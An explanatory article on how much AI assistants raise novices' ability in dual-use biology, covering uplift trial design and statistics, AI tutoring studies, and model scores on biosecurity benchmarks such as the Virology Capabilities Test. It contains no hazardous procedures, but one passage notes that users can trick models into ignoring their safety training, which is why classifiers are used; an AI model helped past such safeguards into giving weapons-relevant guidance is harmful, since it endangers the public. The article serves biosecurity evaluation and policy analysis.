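# How far AI assistants raise a novice's understanding of dangerous biology

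## What it means to raise a novice's knowledge of biology

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text and can answer questions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on LLMs. People ask them biology questions, such as what a virus is, why a houseplant is dying, or how to read the methods section of a journal article. Much of biology is dual-use, which means that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Knowing how a microbe grows helps people make vaccines, but it could also help someone hurt others. The difficult parts of biology take long training, which has so far kept most people away from them. Governments and AI companies therefore want to know whether an assistant helps a novice, a person with little or no hands-on training in a biology laboratory, learn these parts faster, and by how much.

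It is hard to say how much an AI assistant raises a novice's knowledge of biology, because that knowledge covers several abilities and any increase has to be measured against a baseline.

### Theory, protocol and execution

A common school experiment shows how these abilities differ. Pupils put warm water, sugar and baker's yeast into a bottle and stretch a balloon over the neck. After a while the balloon swells.

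Yeast is a living, single-celled fungus. It breaks down sugar for energy and gives off carbon dioxide, which fills the balloon. A pupil who understands this theory can predict results she has never seen, such as getting hardly any gas without sugar, or none with boiling water because the heat kills the yeast.

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. This one is short and gives the amounts, the order of the steps, the temperature and the waiting time. To understand it, and not just read it, the pupil should know why the water is warm, how much each amount matters, why the teacher wants a second bottle without sugar, and what to suspect if the balloon stays limp (old yeast, water that was too hot, or a leak at the neck).

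Someone then has to do the experiment, and mistakes can happen. The balloon might slip off the wet glass, or water that felt warm might actually be hot. Two pupils who have the same card and understand it equally well can therefore get different results. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn through practice or from a mentor. Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier the lack of it is in a real laboratory.

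A person can have any one of these three levels (theory, protocol, execution) without the others. A small child can inflate the balloon with a parent's help and no theory, and someone who has read a good chapter on fermentation may have no idea how much yeast to use. So evidence of a gain at one level is weak evidence of a gain at another. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues distinguished help with knowledge from what they call "real uplift", where an untrained person becomes able to do a complex task competently. They think a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post about the pilot, adds that a plausible account of an experiment tends to score well on text-only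 tests, and that a protocol that is correct on paper still fails if the novice cannot turn it into the right small actions.

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) make finer distinctions, asking evaluators to measure five things separately: finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. They also warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. The three levels are enough for most purposes here, although troubleshooting falls between the second and third, because a person can diagnose a failed experiment from a description but it helps to have the experiment at hand.

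### How the question arose in 2023

Two papers from June 2023 set off much of the debate. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four people. They questioned several chatbots, including GPT-4, for one hour to see whether such tools could help non-experts toward causing a pandemic. The researchers found the answers alarming enough to publish, but acknowledged that the exercise was qualitative, with no pre-registered plan, repeated prompts or detailed records. The groups reported what the chatbots had told them but did not carry anything out, so the exercise bears on the first two levels of competence at most.

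Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated LLMs from biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological material. He expected design tools to raise the ceiling of what the most capable groups could do. LLMs, he thought, would mainly bring existing capabilities within reach of more people. But he called most of these risks speculative, and he left it open whether the LLMs of the day taught dual-use topics any better than a search engine did. He also named the gap in the MIT exercise, which had no group that looked for the same information on the internet. (The students could even consult search engines on their own devices during the hour, which blurs the matter further.)

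Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics thought an LLM could give a malicious person nothing that a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, replied in the article that receiving the information already put together differs greatly from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Both positions are guesses about how much an LLM adds to a search engine, which an experiment can measure. Sandbrink asked for such studies, and in the same year the White House issued an executive order on AI that called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological and other threats.

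### Uplift and its arithmetic

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI assistant than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers randomly assign novices to two groups and give both the same tasks and the same web access, but let only one group use LLMs. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift this way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) in effect uses the same definition. Its internet-only group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but not chatbots or the AI summaries above search results.

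The choice of comparison matters, and an assistant can be compared with sources of help other than the internet. Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging and forbade posting on forums in both groups, so nobody could ask a knowledgeable person a question. Such a trial doesn't directly measure how an assistant compares with a professor. The internet comparison also gets harder to keep free of AI each year. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that AI now writes some of what they find. Researchers now have to construct an "internet alone" condition, which resembles the web of a few years ago more than the one people use.

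People also use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, meant help to people who want to do harm. OpenAI has used the term for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human. A figure for uplift is therefore worth little unless the reader knows which people, task, AI system and comparison it refers to.

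Suppose those are settled. Let $p_A$ be the share of people with an assistant who succeed and $p_I$ the share who succeed with the internet only. Studies report the gap between them in three ways:

$$\text{absolute difference} = p_A - p_I$$

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_A}{p_I}$$

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_I/(1-p_I)}$$

("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the event that researchers count is often an illness. Here it is success.)

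In an invented example, 200 novices have to explain why a loaf of bread failed to rise. Of the 100 with an assistant, 60 get it right, compared with 40 of the 100 with only the internet. The absolute difference is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, meaning 50% more novices succeeded with the assistant. The odds of a correct answer are 60/40 = 1.5 with the assistant and 40/60 ≈ 0.67 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

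All three numbers describe the same 200 people, but 2.25 sounds a good deal more impressive than 1.5. The relation between them is

$$\text{odds ratio} = \text{risk ratio} \times \frac{1-p_I}{1-p_A}$$

and whenever the assistant helps, the last fraction is greater than one. The odds ratio then always exceeds the risk ratio. The two nearly coincide when success is rare in both groups and drift apart as it becomes common. This has already caused some confusion: the much-quoted finding of Zhang and colleagues that novices with LLMs were "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and the accuracies they give, roughly 5% and a little over 17%, stand in a ratio of about 3.4. Neither kind of ratio reveals the starting point, either. A risk ratio of 2 fits a rise from 1 success in 100 to 2, and also a rise from 40 to 80.

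Chance also affects results. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the bread result (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. With 10 people in each group and the same shares, it would run from roughly −23 to +63, so the data would be compatible with either a large benefit or a moderate harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks for reports to be clear about what a small experiment can and cannot show.

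A model's own score shows what help might be available, but how much of that help reaches a novice has to be measured separately. Suppose a model answers the bread question correctly 85 times out of 100. None of the formulas uses that figure. Novices with only the internet might have done just as well, in which case there is no uplift. Or the model might be able to give the right answer, but the novice fails to ask for it. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to score models, often consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong reply. In the experiment of Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

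### Who counts as a novice

Each study sets its own definition of a novice. Hong and colleagues admitted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Even so, half of their participants were in biological sciences and another 32% were in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, while only 18% came from the humanities or elsewhere. Most (81%) were undergraduates. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film, communications, psychology and computing, answered the written questions. A separate group of 47, with scientific or technical training and some programming, took the coding tasks. The Los Alamos pilot recruited ten employees of a national laboratory who had never done bench work. The MIT students had no relevant technical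 background, but they had heard experts lecture on biological risk.

A third-year biology student who has never used a pipette and a film graduate who last studied biology at school are both novices. Their practical skills are about the same, but the biology student is years ahead in theory, which affects uplift in two opposing ways. She will probably do better with the internet alone, so she has less to gain from an assistant. But she can also ask an assistant better questions and judge its answers, which is why Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university biology may benefit more than complete beginners. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and an average over a mixed group can hide the answer.

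Policy documents use still broader terms. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, focuses on models that would significantly enable "non-expert actors" compared with other resources. A non-expert may well have spent a year in a laboratory. The document also cautions that uplift alone may not overcome practical requirements such as access to a laboratory.

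### What remains when the assistant is gone

Everything so far concerns what people achieve while using the assistant. A pupil may correctly explain, with its help, that the water was too hot for the yeast, but still not know what to check when she faces another limp balloon without it the next week. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, treats assisted performance and retained competence as separate things to measure, and experiments outside biology suggest that this distinction is right.

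In one field experiment, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without a tutor built on GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised practice grades by 48%, but once the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a case that comes close to the definition of uplift. Management consultants did data-science tasks better while they had GPT-4, so the assisted uplift was positive. The retained uplift was about zero, because they did no better on questions afterwards than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

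However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later, unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations (roughly a quarter of the typical spread between test-takers), and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Similarly, in the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse after it was removed. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and keener or stronger learners may choose explanations more often, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations causes learning or that asking for answers prevents it.

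What the later test asks also matters, because it is easier to remember why this balloon stayed limp than to work out why a different one did. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that part of the benefit remained after the assistant was removed, with modest gains for less educated participants. The paper says the gains "carry over" and avoids the word "learning" because the follow-up came immediately and concerned the task that people had just done.

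The two biology trials of 2026 scored people while they still had their assigned tools, so the results show how well they performed with help. They don't show whether novices understood more biology than before. Assisted performance may well be what matters for misuse, since a person at home can keep the assistant open. But novices still need some knowledge of their own to notice when the assistant gives a wrong answer.

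## How an assistant could teach, and how it differs from a professor

A novice needs to know some biology to notice when an assistant is wrong, and the assistant might be able to teach it to her. It could gather information from scattered sources, explain jargon at her level, answer her follow-up questions and check her reasoning. A professor can do all of this and can also watch her lab work in person.

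### How the teaching could work

Suppose the pupil whose balloon stayed limp wants to know why. The information she needs is public but scattered. She could read on a baking website that old yeast loses its strength, in a textbook about the effect of temperature, and on a teachers' forum about balloons that leak at the neck. None of these pages is about her bottle, and she would not think to look up how long yeast keeps unless she already suspected it was the problem. If she describes what she did, an assistant can give all three explanations in one reply and suggest which to check first. It can do this because developers train LLMs on a wide range of text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that the training data include scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology, alongside material on almost everything else.

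Her textbook may also say that under anaerobic conditions yeast ferments glucose to ethanol and carbon dioxide. She can look up "anaerobic", but the definition may contain two more words she doesn't know. An assistant can tell her that yeast can live on sugar without air, and that it makes alcohol and the gas in her balloon. If her older brother, who has had a year of chemistry, finds that too simple, the assistant can add that each molecule of glucose yields two of ethanol and two of carbon dioxide. Someone who would have given up on the textbook may gain a lot from this, though someone who could already read it gains little.

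Answers lead the learner to new questions, such as whether honey would work, or why bakers leave dough in a warm place if heat kills yeast. The second question shows that she has confused warm with hot, and a textbook can't respond to that. Older tutoring programs couldn't do much with it either. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) explains that those programs chose from replies their developers had scripted and struggled with questions outside the planned path, whereas an LLM writes a new reply to whatever the learner types.

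An assistant can teach only if the learner writes to it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that 18 middle schools used in daily remedial maths sessions. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of messages asked about the maths or showed any reasoning. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with similar practice without generative AI. A meta-analysis of human tutoring found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. An adult who has chosen her own topic would probably ask more than a child in a remedial class, so these figures may understate how much a motivated novice would gain.

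When an assistant checks a learner's reasoning, the learner goes first. A pupil experimenting with yeast might write that twice the sugar will produce twice the gas. The assistant could explain that the yeast may not ferment the extra sugar fast enough, or it could ask her what else the amount of gas depends on and let her find the flaw herself.

Asher and colleagues compared these two styles in an experiment with 400 American adults who had failed a screening question about turning a word problem into an equation. The participants practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer, a second saw the answer with a general explanation, and a third saw both of these plus an LLM's account of their particular mistake. The fourth group instead entered a chat in which an LLM withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. People in the chat group corrected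 64% of their errors during the dialogue. On later test questions that resembled the practice, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the people who had read explanations, though their session took nearly twice as long. The personalised explanations worked no better than the general ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing only the correct answer. The researchers had predicted that the dialogue would not improve learning, so they are unlikely to have steered the study toward this result.

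This result counts against the view that an assistant teaches mainly by tailoring its explanations. When a novice asks an ordinary chatbot why the balloon is limp, it explains, and it asks guiding questions only if she or a developer has requested them. People also use the tool differently. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites survey work on college students in science and technical subjects in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

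### The objection that the information is already public

If everything the pupil needs is on the web, an assistant may only save her time. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a version of this objection for dangerous biology in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that what matters is "marginal risk", the increase over what people can already do with existing tools such as a search engine. They reviewed the published experiments that compared LLMs with the internet and found no clear evidence of a statistically significant gain. They also cite an American government commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs provided no information that wasn't already online.

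Jasper Götting replies that people who search for the pieces themselves will probably fail, so he treats finding and combining information as itself a barrier. The Transformer article that quotes him contains a small example. Its author, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a free public database and could make little of the results. The author writes that Claude could explain the terms, but that a person without more expertise would still find it exhausting to do anything with them. So a fact can be public and still be unusable to most people, and an explanation helps only partly.

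The objection is about what information exists, while Götting's reply is about what a particular person can find and use in the time she has. Uplift experiments measure what people can find and use, because everyone in the internet-only group has access to the public information. If searching were no obstacle, that group would do as well as the group with an assistant, but in the trial by Zhang and colleagues it did much worse. The experiments that Peppin and colleagues reviewed were too small to rule out a moderate effect even at the time, and they tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

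Peppin and colleagues make a second, stronger argument. They point out that information is usually an early step, and that a person who wants to cause harm also needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. In 2024, they knew of no study that traced better access to information through to these later steps. This argument applies even if an assistant's answers are flawless.

### What trials of AI tutoring have found

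Trials in general education can separate learning from assisted performance because researchers can test students after the lesson. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which practice grades rose and exam grades fell. The experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

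The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127%, far more than the unrestricted one. But Asher and colleagues point out that its users learned no more than classmates who had practised with a textbook and notes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they could learn.

In biology, an uplift trial that lets people keep the assistant while they work is more like the practice sessions than the exam. Like the Turkish students before the exam, a novice who scores well in such a trial may not have learned to do the work alone.

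A physics experiment at Harvard had a much better result. The Hechinger Report describes how Gregory Kestin, a lecturer there, and his colleagues randomly assigned fewer than 200 undergraduates either to attend their usual class or to study the same topic in their dormitory with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the next week, so every student learned one topic each way, either surface tension or fluid flow. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by short tests before and after each session, and they took less time. The class was also a fair comparison, because Kestin avoids traditional lectures and instead has students work on problems together and gives them feedback.

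But he had given the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and had instructed it to keep replies short, give away one step at a time and encourage students to try first. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom. So the experiment shows that students can learn new material from an assistant, and retain it at least until a test at the end of the session, when an expert has prepared the lesson and somebody makes sure they sit through it. A novice at home with a general chatbot has neither the prepared lesson nor the supervision. The experiment also compared the tutor with a class, so it is weak evidence about how the tutor would compare with an hour alone with the professor.

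Two later trials did use one-to-one human teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, reports on 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received a pre-written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a text chat with LearnLM, a model that Google had adapted for teaching. When the pupils tried the same question again, 65% succeeded after a hint, 91% after a human tutor and 93% after LearnLM. On the first question of the next unit, which was a harder test, the figures were 56%, 61% and 66%. The interval for the difference between the two kinds of tutor on that question runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, which includes zero. Human tutors also read every LearnLM message before the pupil did and could rewrite it, so the trial compares human tutors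 with human tutors who had a model drafting their messages.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working alone. The researchers' company, Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23. They took two tests with questions in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Between the tests, each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with light instructions. Their students gained about 6 percentage points more than the students who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI groups gained 0.58 points less than the group with human tutors (90% interval −2.18 to 1.03).

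The researchers call this "statistically equivalent", meaning that the interval lies entirely within a margin they set at about 4.1 points either way. That margin is generous, at two-thirds of the whole benefit of tutoring. The interval is narrower, but it is still consistent with AI tutors falling short by about a third of that benefit. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal half of the exam alone. Even so, *StudentBench* is strong evidence that current models can tutor about as well as a paid expert in an hour of exam preparation.

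It doesn't show whether the learning lasts, because the second test followed immediately. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that this weakness is common when they audited the research on LLM tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*. Many studies judge the quality of the teaching, fewer measure what people learn, and very few check whether learners remember it later or can apply it to a different problem. They conclude that LLM tutors can improve learning, depending on how the tutor teaches and how much effort the learner puts in.

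The kind of tool matters as well. In a study of 148 people, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, 2025) gave students a chatbot for general questions and a separate tool that reviewed their attempts at mathematical proofs. Access to the tools improved their homework. Less confident students used both tools more. Heavier use of the chatbot was associated with lower midterm scores, and heavier use of the proof reviewer with higher final exam scores. Students chose how much to use each tool, so these associations are only suggestive. They do agree with Asher and colleagues' findings, since the proof reviewer requires an attempt first and the chatbot doesn't.

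### Professor and assistant compared

An assistant's most obvious advantage over a professor is availability. Few people outside a university can ask a biology professor a question, especially late at night. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that an hour with the cheapest model in their study cost about 7 cents to run, and they took $75 as the going rate for a human tutor. For most novices, the realistic alternative to an assistant is therefore a search engine or nothing, which is a good reason for uplift trials to use an internet-only group. An assistant could also be a worse teacher than a professor and still make a bigger difference overall, because it reaches so many more people.

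An assistant also covers more subjects than a professor. A microbiologist can explain fermentation better than almost anyone, but she might send the pupil elsewhere with a question about the pressure of the rubber or how to plot the results. An assistant answers all of these questions in the same conversation. The professor knows her own subject more deeply, and has probably seen the textbook account fail a few times and remembers why.

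The evidence on whether an assistant's patience helps pupils is mixed. A pupil can ask an assistant the same question five times, and Burns argues that learners admit confusion more easily when no person is there to judge them. In the British trial, however, LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had lost interest or already understood, and 44% of the human tutors' edits were to change the pace. About another fifth adjusted the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before.

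LearnLM's answers were very reliable in that trial, where the human tutors found only five factual errors in the 3,617 messages it drafted. But the subject was school maths, and LearnLM had received the question, an explanation of the likely misconception and other background. Kestin's tutor also had the solutions. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students using one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, disputed the answer to about 11% of the quantitative problems they had tried. Nobody verified those complaints, and some must have been the students' own mistakes. Professors make mistakes too, but a good one will usually say when a question is outside her field, whereas an assistant may give a wrong detail, such as a water temperature, as confidently as a right one, and a beginner has little to check it against.

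A professor can also take the bottle, dry the neck and show the pupil how far to pull the balloon down. This is faster than any description and conveys some of the tacit knowledge that a written card leaves out. An assistant that communicates in text can only describe the movement, which may not be enough.

The professor's ability to see the pupil's work may matter even more than her ability to use her hands. Suppose the pupil says she followed the card exactly and nothing happened. The professor sees steam rising from the water. An assistant can ask how hot the water was, but the pupil will say "warm" because she doesn't know she has made a mistake, and the assistant will then reason from her wrong answer. A photograph helps if she thinks to photograph the right thing. Even in text, nobody seems to know how well AI tutors cope with a learner who stays stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided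 AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* notes that most research judges single replies or uses simulated students, and reports finding no earlier study of whether a tutor with teaching safeguards changes its help when a student stays stuck. Kestin himself told The Hechinger Report that current AI does poorly at tasks that require knowing a lot about a person, such as what she has already learned or which metaphor might work for her. He thinks it is better suited to introducing new material.

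This disadvantage isn't permanent, as trials in surgical training show. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience, divided almost equally between an AI tutor, a human expert and a control group. In one trial the AI tutor and the expert did not differ significantly, and in another students scored better with the AI tutor. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, which probably covers some of the same trials, pooled four studies with 268 people and found a small advantage for AI tutoring on a scale of technical skill that experts score (0.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.39). It rates the certainty of this finding as low, and the trainees found the AI's teaching more mentally taxing. Simulated surgery also lets a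 computer measure a trainee's performance as she works, while an assistant that answers typed questions about a bottle and a balloon gets no such measurements.

Neither of the two large biology trials of 2026 had a group taught by a human mentor. Hong and colleagues say that other studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and are short or limited to ten people or fewer. Most of the evidence comparing AI with human teachers comes from maths, physics, exam preparation and surgery. It suggests that an assistant can come close to a good teacher on theory, where the learner can describe the whole problem in words, but there is much less reason to expect this in laboratory work.

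### Judging why someone wants to know

A professor who has taught a student for a year has some idea of what kind of person he is. If he asks how to grow a dangerous organism, she can ask him why, refuse to help, and tell a colleague or the authorities. She may also miss the danger, because she is busy and people lie. An assistant's provider serves many more people and knows very little about each of them, so it may not be able to tell a curious student from a dangerous one who types the same question. But it can apply the same check to every request and review everything an account has asked.

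Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that since mid-2025 the company has run a separate classifier, a program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, because users can trick any model into ignoring its training. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of running costs. Only some competitors have similar filters, and he says nothing obliges a company to keep them. When people download a model and run it at home, no provider is there to check the conversation.

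The essay also contains the best-known argument for why this matters. Amodei writes that causing mass harm takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that the two rarely occur together. People with the skill have typically spent years on a doctorate and have a career and a stable life to lose, while people who want to cause such harm often lack the discipline to acquire the skill. If an assistant could give that skill to anyone, this protection would disappear.

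He is concerned less about isolated facts than about guidance over weeks or months, which he compares to technical support helping a non-technical person fix a computer. This guidance uses two of the mechanisms above, answering follow-up questions and checking reasoning, and continues until the thing works. The analogy is imperfect because computers produce error messages that a customer can read out over the telephone. A limp balloon gives no such message, so the helper depends on what the novice happens to notice.

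Amodei rejects the claim that the information was all on Google. He says some key steps and much practical know-how were never there, and that by the end of 2023 LLMs already went beyond a search engine on some steps. He adds that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested the models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The essay doesn't say how the company measured this, so the figure is only weak evidence, especially since Anthropic has an interest both in its models seeming powerful and in its safeguards seeming necessary.

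The objection Amodei himself rates highest is about motive. People who want to kill at random are often erratic, and may lack the patience for a project that takes months even with a guide. In the Transformer article, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University makes the related point that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

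Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and a single exception would be enough. The doctorates also support his case about as well as they support Batalis's. If long training selects for steady people with a lot to lose, their good record is weak evidence of what others would do with the same ability. Evidence on whether an assistant can give an ordinary person that ability would help decide between the two views. Whether it can depends first on how much biology the models get right.

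## What models score on biology tests by themselves

The best models now outscore human experts on several hard biology tests, often by a wide margin. They do less well on some tests of protocols and real laboratory data. Researchers give these tests to a model working by itself, so the scores measure the help available, not how much that help raises a novice's understanding.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

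The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three publicly described benchmarks that AI companies use most often to assess biological risk. The questions concern dual-use methods, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material. Many include an image. The writers aimed for questions that nobody could find on the internet.

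*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by the SecureBio researcher Cai, describes the format. The model is given an experiment that needs troubleshooting, along with the necessary information, and has to decide which factors matter. A harmless version might describe the limp balloon and list five statements: the yeast may have been old, the water may have been too hot, the neck may leak, yeast needs light, and the sugar has to go in last. The first three are correct. A model gets the mark only if it selects all three and nothing else.

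This all-or-nothing scoring makes the test much harder than it looks. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, with each judgement independent of the others, gets the whole question right only about a third of the time:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Someone who guesses true or false at random for each statement has about a 3% chance (1 in 32) of getting the whole question right, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options.

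Virologists average about 22% on the VCT, and the best recent model scores about 61%, nearly three times as high. If every question had five independent statements that all had to be judged correctly, those scores would correspond to judging about 74% and 91% of individual statements correctly. The model's lead is smaller by that measure but still large, because the model would misjudge 9% of statements and the virologists 26%.

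Real mistakes aren't independent, so these conversions are only rough. Two people can each judge about 80% of the statements correctly, yet one scores zero because she gets one statement wrong in every question, while the other scores 80% because all her mistakes fall in a fifth of the questions. Strict marking makes sense if a single wrong belief ruins the experiment. But a pupil with a limp balloon could still get a lot out of an answer with four correct statements and one silly one, especially if she checks the yeast first.

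### How the scores compare with experts

SecureBio asked about three dozen leading virologists to take portions of the test. Epoch AI notes that they averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, with access to the internet. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had already matched the median virologist, according to Cai.

Models have since scored well above that level. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before and higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's June model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the latest result, about 61% for a model that OpenAI released in November. That is roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra scored.

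Press reports from the spring gave somewhat higher numbers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55 to 61%, while SecureBio's own figure for the best model in April was 52.0%. The article doesn't explain the gap, but it might reflect whether testers included the questions with images or how they counted refusals, since both can change scores. The article also says that scores in this range are on a par with teams of top virologists. That is a useful correction to the 22%, which describes experts working alone, because scientists in real laboratories have colleagues to consult.

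SecureBio has made several related tests, and models have improved less steadily on them. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, so it is arguably closer than the VCT to the problems a novice would face. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol about 60%. World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer in their own words, and graders check each answer against a list of points that it must or must not contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on both tests, and SecureBio describes Astra's overall results as mixed, without a distinct step up in biological capability.

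SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years and models from nine companies. The leading models on it have passed the expert baselines and their scores are still rising, though the newest model isn't always the best on every test.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. Some models decline to answer many of the questions, and SecureBio often reports a "refusal-corrected" score that leaves those questions out. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 40 right, it scores 28% when refusals count as failures and 70% after the correction. The corrected score is a better measure of the model's knowledge, provided that the declined questions weren't unusually hard or easy, but it doesn't show well what the public gets from the model. SecureBio says this about its own figures, which come partly from versions of the model without the safeguards that ordinary users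 meet.

Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology test, but it refused more than half of the questions, and nobody knows how it would have done on those.

Individual expert scores can also be unreliable, because experts often answer only some of the questions. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. A score based on so few questions mostly reflects luck and can greatly overstate or understate an expert's ability. The average across three dozen virologists is much steadier than any individual's score, so the finding that models beat the typical expert on the VCT is more reliable than the finding that they beat every expert.

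### Troubleshooting and protocols in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has its own private tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. The biology set has over 280 open-ended questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, reading the output of computational tools, and general knowledge. People with a doctorate or equivalent experience scored 38%. A model first beat them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher.

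That "60% higher" is relative to the experts' 38%, so the score was about 61%, not 98%. The institute also reports its troubleshooting results relative to the experts' score. Experts scored 44% on the kinds of problems that come up when people set up an experiment or check whether it worked. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best systems later scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or a little over 80% in absolute terms. By the time of the report, every leading model the institute tested beat the experts at troubleshooting.

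In the protocol tests, models wrote detailed instructions for laboratory procedures, and other LLMs graded them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing, so the procedure could not work as written. The first models to write feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. A model writes such a protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours, and the model can adapt the wording to the reader's level of knowledge.

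An LLM grader could give a high score to a protocol that is fluent but wrong, so the institute also had a selection of protocols tried in a laboratory, and these proved feasible. This is better evidence than a written score alone. It shows that some protocols contained what a person needs, though it covers only the protocols the institute selected.

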